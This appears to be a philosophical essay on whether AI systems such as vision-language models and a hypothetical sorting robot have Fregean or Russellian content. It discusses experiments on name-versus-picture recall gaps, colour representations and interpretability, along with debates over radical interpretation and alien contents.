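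Millar argues that adding modes of presentation does not rescue the view either. Chalmers's condition for an object is roughly that it is causing a certain part of the experience. On Millar's reading, if two parts present their objects as distinct, each condition must add that the object is not causing the other part. Stretch causes both parts, so he meets neither condition, and the experience has the same content as a hallucination of two dogs. Chalmers could reject this addition and hold that each part still picks out Stretch, while a separate element of the Fregean content represents the two objects as distinct. That content is false but coherent. Its Russellian counterpart is still impossible, but a Fregean would not expect the perceiver to notice this, just as the astronomer does not notice the impossibility when she believes that Hesperus is not Phosphorus.

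Even if Millar's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that perception has modes of presentation. The existential content that there is a dog on the left and a different dog on the right also explains all three differences. Millar says that almost any view without particular objects in the content would do equally well.

The same applies to a robot that sees Stretch and fetches two biscuits. We can observe the effects of its visual state even if it has no experiences. If it can reason, we can also ask whether fetching two biscuits made sense given that state. The simplest explanation of its behavior is that the state falsely represents two dogs. To show that the robot has two modes of presentation of Stretch, we would need evidence that each half of the scene gives it a separate way of picking him out.

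### A square and a diamond

Peacocke's example of the square and the diamond concerns a shape instead of an object. Someone who sees a square turned 45 degrees as a diamond may wonder whether its angles are right angles, but she would not wonder this if she saw it as a tilted square.

Peacocke explains the difference by symmetry. Someone who sees the figure as a square perceives its symmetry about the lines through the midpoints of its sides, and someone who sees it as a diamond perceives its symmetry about the lines through its corners. A Russellian can accept this and say that the two experiences attribute different symmetries to the figure, which has both. A Fregean can say that the experiences present one shape in two ways, but needs contents with a finer structure than intensions to explain the difference.

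One way to test whether a vision-language model can represent the same figure differently is to keep the figure fixed and change what surrounds it. Getting the answers "square" and "diamond" for a square shown in two orientations would not be enough, because the model may use the two words for the two orientations. People tend to see a square standing on one corner as a tilted square when it is in a diagonal row of such figures. If adding the row changed the model's answers about the sides and corners of one figure, the model would be representing the same figure differently. The Russellian explanation would still be available, so this experiment could show that there are two representations but not that they differ in mode of presentation.

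### Facts about shown and named things

Landmarks and famous people make better test cases, because a model may be able to answer many questions about them. An experimenter can ask which country a tower is in, either naming the tower or showing a photograph of it. Plausibly, the name picks out the tower that people call by that name, and the photograph picks out the tower whose light produced the image. These could be different towers, for instance if the photograph shows a replica. Only the photograph presents the tower perceptually, so the experiment compares a perceptual presentation with a linguistic one.

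Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, collected 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. For each model, they kept only the pictures whose subject it identified correctly. Then they asked for a fact about the subject, such as the name of Robin Williams's spouse, giving either his name or his photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 45.3 per cent of the time with names and 27.6 per cent with pictures. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6 and 43.3 per cent. When the question was about a relative, the models often answered with the name of the person in the picture, as though they had identified that person but not gone on to recall the relative.

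Pictures can also help. A footballer's French national shirt suggests that he speaks French, so the gap may be larger than these figures indicate.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 1,000 questions each, also discarding pictures that a model misidentified. Eleven did worse with pictures than with names. LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23 per cent correctly, against 41 per cent for the language model it was built from. GPT-4o scored 73 per cent with pictures and 77 with names. Two Gemma 3 models did equally well with both, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures. The LLaVA comparison is between two systems, so it is weaker evidence on whether one system represents a thing in two ways.

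Venhoff and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to timing. Language models retrieve facts about a named thing mostly in their early layers. The LLaVA models identify what a picture shows only in later layers, after the processing that would have retrieved the facts. The researchers took questions that a LLaVA model had answered incorrectly and its language model had answered correctly, and copied the language model's early-layer outputs into the LLaVA model. This recovered 35 per cent of the lost accuracy on average, while copying them to random positions recovered 16 per cent.

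Timing is probably not the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues found that some models could identify certain people and things using only information from the first few layers, yet the gap was no smaller for these. In one version of LLaVA-MORE, it was 18.2 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for those that needed more processing.

Language models have shown similar gaps between two names. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to answer that B is A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. But the models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, and in 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues found that training on reversed text as well greatly reduced the problem. The curse therefore came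 largely from the order in which the models had learned the words, and gave no reason to think that they had two modes of presentation of one person and doubted that they were the same person.

### New information about a shown or named thing

A test of recall can't show what a model would accept or doubt. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, came closer by giving models information that contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, a model might read that a building it knows to be in France is in Italy, and then be asked where the building is. The question either named the building or showed a picture of it. They used only cases where the model could identify the thing in the picture and had given the usual answer when nothing contradicted it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model kept its old answer.

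| Model | Question | Thing named | Thing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | country of a building | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | birth year of a celebrity | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | artist of a work | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | artist of a work | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | artist of a work | 37.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | country of a building | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | artist of a work | 13.1 | 6.7 |

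The first row looks very much like a Frege case. Gemma-3-12B nearly always accepted the new location when the building was named and usually rejected it when the building was shown. Venhoff and colleagues had found that the same model recalled facts equally well from names and pictures, so equal recall does not imply that a model treats the two presentations alike.

But the model gave its answers in separate runs, and a Frege case requires one subject who has both attitudes and can consider them together. An experimenter could put the name and the picture in a single conversation, ask both questions, and then ask whether the buildings are the same. If the model answered yes but still gave two locations, its answers would contradict each other. If it answered that it could not tell, and gave a good reason, this would be much better evidence of two modes of presentation.

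The models' internal processing also suggests a less interesting explanation, based on timing. When a question named the thing, attention to the contradictory text normally suppressed retrieval of the old fact, and blocking that attention made the old answer much more likely. When a question used a picture, blocking it had only a small effect, apparently because recognition came too late for the text to suppress retrieval. This difference in timing can explain the two answers without any uncertainty about whether the named and pictured buildings are the same.

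### Three explanations of a gap

One explanation is that the model does not recognise the tower. It represents that the picture contains a tower but does not represent that particular tower, so it has nothing to connect with the name. Using only pictures that the model can identify makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a model may recognise a tower when asked what it is but not when asked where it is.

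Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, found evidence that recognition is often the problem. They replaced some of the words in multiple-choice exam questions with pictures of what the words named, such as a gas tank for "gas tank". All 42 models they tested did worse, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points (19.6 on average). The drop was much smaller when they used images of the written words themselves, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising the things pictured rather than from receiving an image.

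Another explanation is that the model has two vehicles with one content. Experiments that give models the same text in two forms show that a difference in vehicle can produce a gap. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview lost 1.6 percentage points when it received text as an image, and GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), several models lost more than 60 points on a set of mathematics problems, but almost all the models did better with images when the text came from real research papers. The words "Eiffel Tower" presumably present the tower in the same way whether the model receives them as text or as an image. If a change of vehicle alone can affect accuracy this much, a gap between names and photographs is weak evidence of two modes of presentation.

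A system can also have two modes of presentation without a gap. An astronomer who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus will infer that Phosphorus is bright as soon as she learns that Hesperus is bright, yet she can still think of Venus in both ways. Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap for the location of buildings, but it might still have two modes of presentation.

To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter could use a building that was not in the training data. She shows the model a photograph captioned "this building closed in May", then a second photograph from another angle, and tells it that the building in the second photograph is called Alder House. She then asks whether Alder House is open. To answer, the model has to recognise the same building in both photographs and connect it with the name, so repeating the name from the prompt would not help. She could also tell the model later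 that the first photograph shows a replica.

| Explanation | Matches the photographs | Told that the building in the second photograph is Alder House | Told that the first photograph shows a replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise | no | cannot conclude that Alder House is closed | no systematic change |
| Two vehicles, one content | yes | may accept the identity and still not use it | no systematic change |
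| Two modes | yes | concludes that Alder House is closed | withdraws that conclusion and keeps the view that the building in the first photograph closed |

The response to the replica is the most informative. A subject with two modes of presentation can consider a situation in which the modes pick out different buildings, and work out which building each of her beliefs concerns. Two connected vehicles that did not also differ in content would not explain this pattern. The test has the same limitation as the lamp test for the sorting robot, because the language model may do the reasoning after the visual state has occurred. A Russellian can also attribute the pattern to separate beliefs about names, photographs and replicas, but this reply faces the same difficulty as it did with the lamps.

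In the nearest existing test, models reasoned in words before answering. Venhoff and colleagues expected this to help because a model could first write down what was in the picture. GPT-4o then scored 79 per cent whether it was given names or pictures, and the gap also disappeared for several other models. It remained large for LLaVA-MORE-8B, which scored 28 per cent against 46 for its language model. But in the experiment with contradictory information, Paraselli and colleagues found that reasoning in words had little effect on the gap. If a model had written the building's name and still applied the new location only when the question named the building, that would suggest that it accepted the identity but used it poorly, rather than that it reasonably doubted it. Telling the models outright that the pictured building was the named one would make this clearer.

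### What people call "red"

A language model that has never received an image can still learn that orange is closer to red than to blue. It might represent redness by a condition such as "the colour that people call 'red'". The sorting robot's condition is instead "the property that normally causes a certain sensory state".

The two conditions pick out different properties in a world where people have always used "red" for green things and "green" for red things. A text-only model in that world would learn from texts in which ripe tomatoes were called "green", so its representation of "red" would pick out greenness. The robot's sensory state would still pick out whatever property normally caused it, regardless of what people called that property. The two primary intensions therefore have different values at this world considered as actual, although both representations may pick out physical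 redness in our world.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, compared the internal states of five text-only models with CIE-LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches the difference people see. They gave the models written colour descriptions and recorded how similar the resulting states were for every pair of colours. If K is the table of these similarities for a model and K′ the corresponding table for CIE-LAB, both centred and scaled, then the alignment is

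A = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ.

The alignment is 1 if the two patterns are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the highest alignment in any layer was between 0.20 and 0.26, depending on the model, and in the last layer it was between 0.08 and 0.17. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached between 0.31 and 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached between 0.07 and 0.10.

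In three of the models, alignment on these samples was highest before any layer had processed the words in context. "Light green" and "dark green" share a word, which makes their initial vectors similar. Some of the match with human vision may therefore come from people using the same word for similar colours. The patterns for different languages matched one another better than they matched CIE-LAB, with alignments of about 0.60 to 0.71 at that stage. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learned how languages name colours more than how colours look. This fits the condition "the colour that people call 'red'", though a weak match with human vision does not by itself show which condition a model uses.

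Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found a more striking resemblance using the codes that specify colours on a screen. In the middle layers of several text-only models, the states for these codes formed a circle much like the human colour wheel, though the circle faded in later layers. But the codes themselves describe the colours. The pairs of symbols in #9B081A, for example, stand for 155 units of red, 8 of green and 26 of blue, so a model can compute a good deal about similarity from the digits alone. The result could support a condition such as "the colour that screens show for this code", but Singh and Chopra warn that it is not evidence of human-like perception.

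An earlier paper, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), compared the similarities among colours for people and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its method tries to pair up the colours from the pattern of similarities alone, without colour labels. A good match would show that a model had learned how colours relate to one another. It would not show how the model picks out any of them, since two systems can share a pattern of similarities even if one learned it from cameras and the other from books.

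Models that receive images could also have a sensory condition. In *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human judgements of colour similarity and found that CLIP came closest. Pixels cause CLIP's states, so a state could pick out redness as the property that normally causes it. But CLIP also learned from captions, so people's colour words may have helped to produce the resemblance. One could train a copy on captions without colour words and see whether the resemblance remained. Loyola and colleagues also included a vision-language model, but they gave it written descriptions, so their results do not show how it represents colours in images.

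A vision-language model could have both the verbal condition and the sensory one, and could reasonably doubt that they picked out the same colour. Suppose a box is labelled "red" but puts the encoder in the state that green things normally cause. The model might consider that the label is wrong, that the lamps are tinted, or that the labellers use "red" for a different colour. If it changed its answer appropriately when it learned which was true, it would be treating "what people call 'red'" and "what normally causes this state" as two ways of picking out a colour.

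## Whether a machine's content is determinate

A functionalist takes the Fregean content of the sorting robot's state S to be the condition "the property that normally causes S in this system". This assumes that the facts about the robot settle which condition S has and what counts as normal, but several assignments of content might fit those facts equally well. Chalmers defines the primary intension of a person's experience in terms of beliefs, which many machines do not have.

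### Endorsement without beliefs

Chalmers defines an experience as accurate at a centered world exactly when every possible belief that endorses it is true there. He leaves endorsement undefined but describes how it works. If Ann sees her apple and comes to believe that something red is in front of her, her belief endorses her experience. A belief that her experience is accurate would not, because it is about the experience, not the world. An endorsing belief may leave out some of what the experience presents, such as the apple's shape, but it may not add anything. A belief that the apple came from her neighbour's tree would therefore not endorse Ann's experience.

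A vision encoder has no beliefs, but the definition only requires possible ones. Suppose that no possible belief endorses the encoder's state R. Then the condition that all beliefs endorsing R are true holds trivially at every centered world, because there are no such beliefs. R's primary intension would be true everywhere, and R could never be inaccurate.

Engineers could supply something like a belief by connecting the encoder to a language model that receives R and outputs "There is a red book." But this output takes R at face value only if it adds nothing to R's content, and R's content is what we are trying to find out. Suppose the engineers connect copies of the encoder to two language models, one trained on captions about the things in photographs and the other on captions about the photographs themselves. Given R, the first outputs "There is a red book," and the second outputs "There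 is a reddish rectangle in the left half of the image." If both outputs take R at face value, the definition implies that R is accurate only if both are true. If only one does, nothing in the encoder shows which.

Chalmers tentatively suggests that a belief could still endorse the experience of an animal without concepts if we imagine the animal with greater cognitive capacities. A dog, for example, might keep its present experiences but gain enough concepts to form beliefs about what it sees. The phenomenal character of its experiences would limit what it could take them to present. An encoder without experiences has no phenomenal character to set this limit, so we would have to decide which beliefs to add and how to connect them to R. The two language models are two ways of doing this.

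A functionalist could require the added beliefs to make sense of what the system already does. This helps with the sorting robot, since a belief about the parcel explains better than a belief about pixels why the robot reaches for the left-hand bin. But an encoder that controls nothing has no behavior for the beliefs to explain. A teleologist could appeal to the task the engineers trained it on, but then the training would determine the content, and the imagined beliefs would only express it.

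### Which part of the system has the content

Many AI systems now combine language models with memory, software tools and sometimes a robot body. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a series of actions. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories and roles. On that view, R could represent a red book because of the encoder's training, and a later state of the language model could represent the same book because of the language model's own training.

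In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He credits this entity with quasi-beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief exactly as interpretivists define a belief, but without claiming that it is a real belief. Such an entity might have something close enough to a belief to endorse a visual state. However, one encoder can process pictures for thousands of conversations, so the visual state and the quasi-belief that endorses it may not belong to the same thing.

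What a state represents can depend on whether "this system" means a policy or an individual robot running it. Suppose that 1,000 robots run copies of one policy, 999 under white lamps and one under tinted lamps. If "this system" means the shared policy, P1 normally causes S, and the robot under the tinted lamps is wrong about its parcels. If it means that individual robot, P2 normally causes S, and the robot is right. To specify a centered world, we have to say whether the policy or the robot is at the center. This problem rarely arises for people, because a person's visual system serves only one perceiver.

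### A year in another warehouse

Even for a single robot, history and present surroundings may support different contents. Suppose that engineers train the robot on a million images in warehouse A, under white lamps. Half the images show parcels with P1, and these parcels come to put the robot in S. The engineers then stop the training and use the robot for a year in warehouse B, where tinted lamps make P2 cause S. The robot handles 10,000 parcels a day, half of which have P2. If we count each training image of a P1 parcel as one occurrence of S, then by the end of the year P1 has caused S 500,000 times and P2 about 1.8 million times.

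In a survey of theories of content, Chalmers notes that teleological theories rely on the environment in which a system evolved or learned, while informational theories rely more on its current environment. On causal theories, a state represents whatever normally causes it. The last two rows of the table give two ways of counting what is normal.

| What determines the content | Property that S attributes after a year in B | If a parcel with P2 causes S |
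|---|---|---|
| What training selected S for | P1 | the robot is wrong |
| What S correlates with in the current environment | P2 | the robot is right |
| The most frequent cause of S over the robot's whole history | P2 | the robot is right, but was wrong before day 100 |
| The most frequent cause of S over the past week | P2 | the robot is right, but was wrong for the first few days |

On day 100, the two causes have occurred equally often over the robot's history. It would be odd if the robot stopped making mistakes at that point, since nothing in the network or the warehouse has changed. A gradual change would be easier to accept here than in Chalmers's case against the physicalists, because with a robot that has no experiences, there is no question of what its experience is like during the change.

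Burge's criterion does not settle the matter either. If S stays the same when the lamps get brighter or dimmer, it may track P1 in warehouse A and P2 in warehouse B equally well. Schellenberg's requirement of good light leaves the question open too.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleological theories. This is a good way to argue that a system has content without relying on any one theory. But theories can agree that a state represents something and disagree about what it represents. The relocated robot, for example, satisfies both a teleological theory and an informational one, and they give it different contents.

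Unless something determines what "normally" means, it is indeterminate which primary intension S has, and not only which property meets a fixed condition. The condition could be "the property that caused S in training" or "the property that usually causes S now". These pick out the same property for a robot that has never moved, but different properties for this one.

The lamp test would not settle it either. A robot that passed would answer P2 once it learned of its move, but this answer is compatible with either content. The robot may have taken S at face value, in which case S attributes P2, or it may have recognised that S was wrong and corrected for the lamps, in which case S attributes P1. If after a year the robot still concludes P1 when it does not think about the lamps, and reaches P2 only by working out their effect, this is some evidence that S attributes P1.

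What people want from the robot may also matter. If the staff in warehouse B want parcels with P1 on the left, the teleological answer explains why they complain about the sorting. If they bought the robot because it puts parcels with P2 on the left, the sorting suits them, and it is less natural to say that the robot is mistaken 5,000 times a day. The disagreement would end if the engineers retrained the robot in warehouse B and the training preserved S because S helped with parcels that have P2, since the history of selection would then support P2 as well.

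In a real model, too, a state's causes and effects have suggested different contents. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations using very many units, only a few of which are active at once. Chalmers describes a unit that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, though other bridges can activate it too. When the researchers amplified the unit, the model talked about the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively. The causes of the unit's activity suggest a content closer to "bridge", and its effects suggest "Golden Gate Bridge". According to Chalmers, theorists increasingly appeal to both causes and effects, because neither seems to be enough. A theory that uses both still needs a rule for which matters more when they conflict.

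### Radical interpretation

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in interpreting people. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how someone who knew only a person's behaviour could work out that person's beliefs, desires and meanings. He called this radical interpretation. In 1974, David Lewis instead gave the interpreter all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system.

Chalmers proposes a version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Engineers can know nearly all of this about a network, although nobody knows as much about Karl's brain. Chalmers hopes they can use it to build a thought log, which would record a system's goals, judgements and probabilities over time. For a system playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per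 cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. For perception, he suggests the log might have to include a mathematical specification of redness, because the content may be too rich to put into words.

Two interpretations of the robot in warehouse A predict all the same movements. On the first, the robot judges that a parcel has P1 and has the goal of putting parcels with P1 on the left. On the second, it judges that the same parcel has P2 and has the goal of putting parcels with P2 on the left. Davidson would exclude the second by the principle of charity, according to which an interpreter should avoid attributing error without good reason. But once the robot has spent a year in warehouse B, the principle supports the first interpretation for its training and the second for its recent work. The interpreter could say that the robot's judgements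 and goal both changed when it moved, but then they changed without any change in its weights.

Marcus Ashby raises this kind of objection to thought logging in *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a poster abstract for ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference. According to interpretivism, a system has whichever attitudes best rationalise its behaviour and internal organisation. Ashby argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well. No single log would then be correct, and what the log contained would depend on the interpreter's choices. He concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify strict constraints, such as ideal rationality, that leave only one interpretation.

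Requiring strict rationality would not settle which interpretation of the robot is correct, because the robot is equally rational on both. In other cases, the requirement could lead an interpreter to attribute too much structure and find a Frege case where there is none. Gemma-3-12B usually accepted a building's new location when a question named the building but not when the question showed it. An interpreter who insists on consistent beliefs will say that the model has two modes of presentation and does not realise that they pick out the same building. An interpreter who allows for lapses can say that the model has one mode of presentation and failed to apply the new information. The evidence about the timing of the model's internal processing favours a lapse.

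The interpretivist's best reply is that an interpreter of a machine can get far more evidence than an interpreter of Karl. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that attributing attitudes is an efficient way to predict both what a system will do and what it would do in other circumstances. Engineers can create many of those circumstances. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found activations that seemed to encode a black tile on a particular square. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. This counts against an interpretation on which the activations merely correlated with the state of the game.

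An interpretation that swaps black and white for every tile and for both players is also consistent with the experiment's results. It predicts the same legal moves because the rules treat the two colours alike. The interpretivist can reply that the choice between these interpretations is unimportant. Davidson compared such alternatives to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. On this reply, a system's content is whatever all the best interpretations have in common.

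The comparison fits the relocated robot less well, because the two interpretations differ on whether the robot is right about the parcel in front of it, whereas changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes an accurate thermometer inaccurate. The interpretivist must either accept that there is no fact about whether the robot is right or add a constraint connecting perceptual states with their causes. In Chalmers's own theory, something like information plays the main role in perception, and inference plays the main role in thought. This would exclude the swapped interpretation in warehouse A, but it would not by itself settle which environment determines the robot's perceptual content after it moves.

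### Contents that match none of ours

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) argues that an AI system might have contents that match none of ours. In the paper's example, people in a community are living shorter lives and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and finds a single crucial factor common to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure weather system. The factor might turn out to be an unknown disease, but it might not correspond to any category that people have or could easily define.

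If so, radical interpretation might not produce a translation. An interpreter could recognise that the system was sorting things but have no concept that sorted them the same way. The interpreter might not even be able to begin, because the method depends on finding beliefs, desires and rational action, and a machine may have none of these.

The sparse autoencoder gives some idea of how hard it would be to recognise contents that people lack. Researchers could interpret just under half of its units in Claude 3 Sonnet, and they relied partly on Claude to do so. The remaining units might carry contents that people lack, contents that the researchers failed to recognise, or no content at all. Failure to interpret a unit is therefore only weak evidence that it carries alien content.

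Cappelen and Dever also think that a machine's contents might depend on facts that play no part in fixing ours. In earlier work, they adapted theories of human language by removing the details specific to people, and allowed that different kinds of AI might need different theories. They go further in their newer paper, suggesting that what GPT-3's sentences mean might depend partly on how Common Crawl, an organisation that collects text from websites, selected and stored the text GPT-3 learned from.

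Not every such proposal is credible. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, Alex says that a pet rock means that it is snowing, because the position of quartz crystals determines meaning in rocks. They answer that a theory of content must explain how the facts it cites could give rise to content, and the position of the crystals does not explain why the rock should be right when it is snowing and wrong when it isn't. If the contents themselves are unfamiliar, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what purpose attributing content serves, such as assessing what a system does and how it moves between states.

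Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise expect any good theory of content for neural networks to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles of content and help predict what happens when someone changes them. The need to explain error gives some reason to prefer the teleological answer about the relocated robot, because information alone does not allow for error. This reason is not decisive, since an informational theory might add its own standard of error.

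Whether the Russellian and Fregean categories would apply to alien contents depends on how those contents differ from ours. The system that studies lifespans attributes a property to patients, birds and weather, so its content has Russellian structure even if no human language has a word for the property. Its content could also have Fregean structure if two of its states picked out this property under different conditions. Experimenters who couldn't name the property could still test whether the system treated both states as being about the same one.

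People might introduce a word for the property, such as Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". If "gloobish" means "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", it gives us a mode of presentation of the property, but not the system's own. Alternatively, we could defer to the system, so that the word simply stands for whatever property the system picks out. We would then share the system's Russellian content, but perhaps not its Fregean content. Cappelen and Dever doubt that such deference is easy, because deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything.

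Some alien contents might lack both kinds of structure. Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own methods. An ordinary map represents a river as being at a certain place, which is enough for an existential Russellian content. In this system's maps, the significance of each symbol might depend on all the others, so that no part of a map attributed anything to a place. The whole map could still be accurate in some possible worlds and inaccurate in others. It would then have a secondary intension, and it could have a different primary intension if what it represented depended on its surroundings. The two-dimensional framework would apply even though the content was not made up of separate objects, properties or modes of presentation.

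A system might also have contents without truth conditions, such as constraints on probabilities. Suppose the sorting robot is in a state that treats P1 as twice as likely as P2 for the parcel in front of it. This state would not be made accurate by the parcel having P1, or inaccurate by it having P2. If content is an accuracy condition, the state has neither Russellian nor Fregean content, though Cappelen and Dever use "content" more broadly and would say that the state has it.

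They suggest that people could still understand such a state by matching it with a content of their own. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, but we can connect it with "I am in pain", which is true or false. Similarly, an engineer could connect the robot's state with the claim that, among parcels that put the robot in this state, twice as many have P1 as P2. The engineer could check that claim by counting parcels, but this would not show that the claim was the content of the robot's state.
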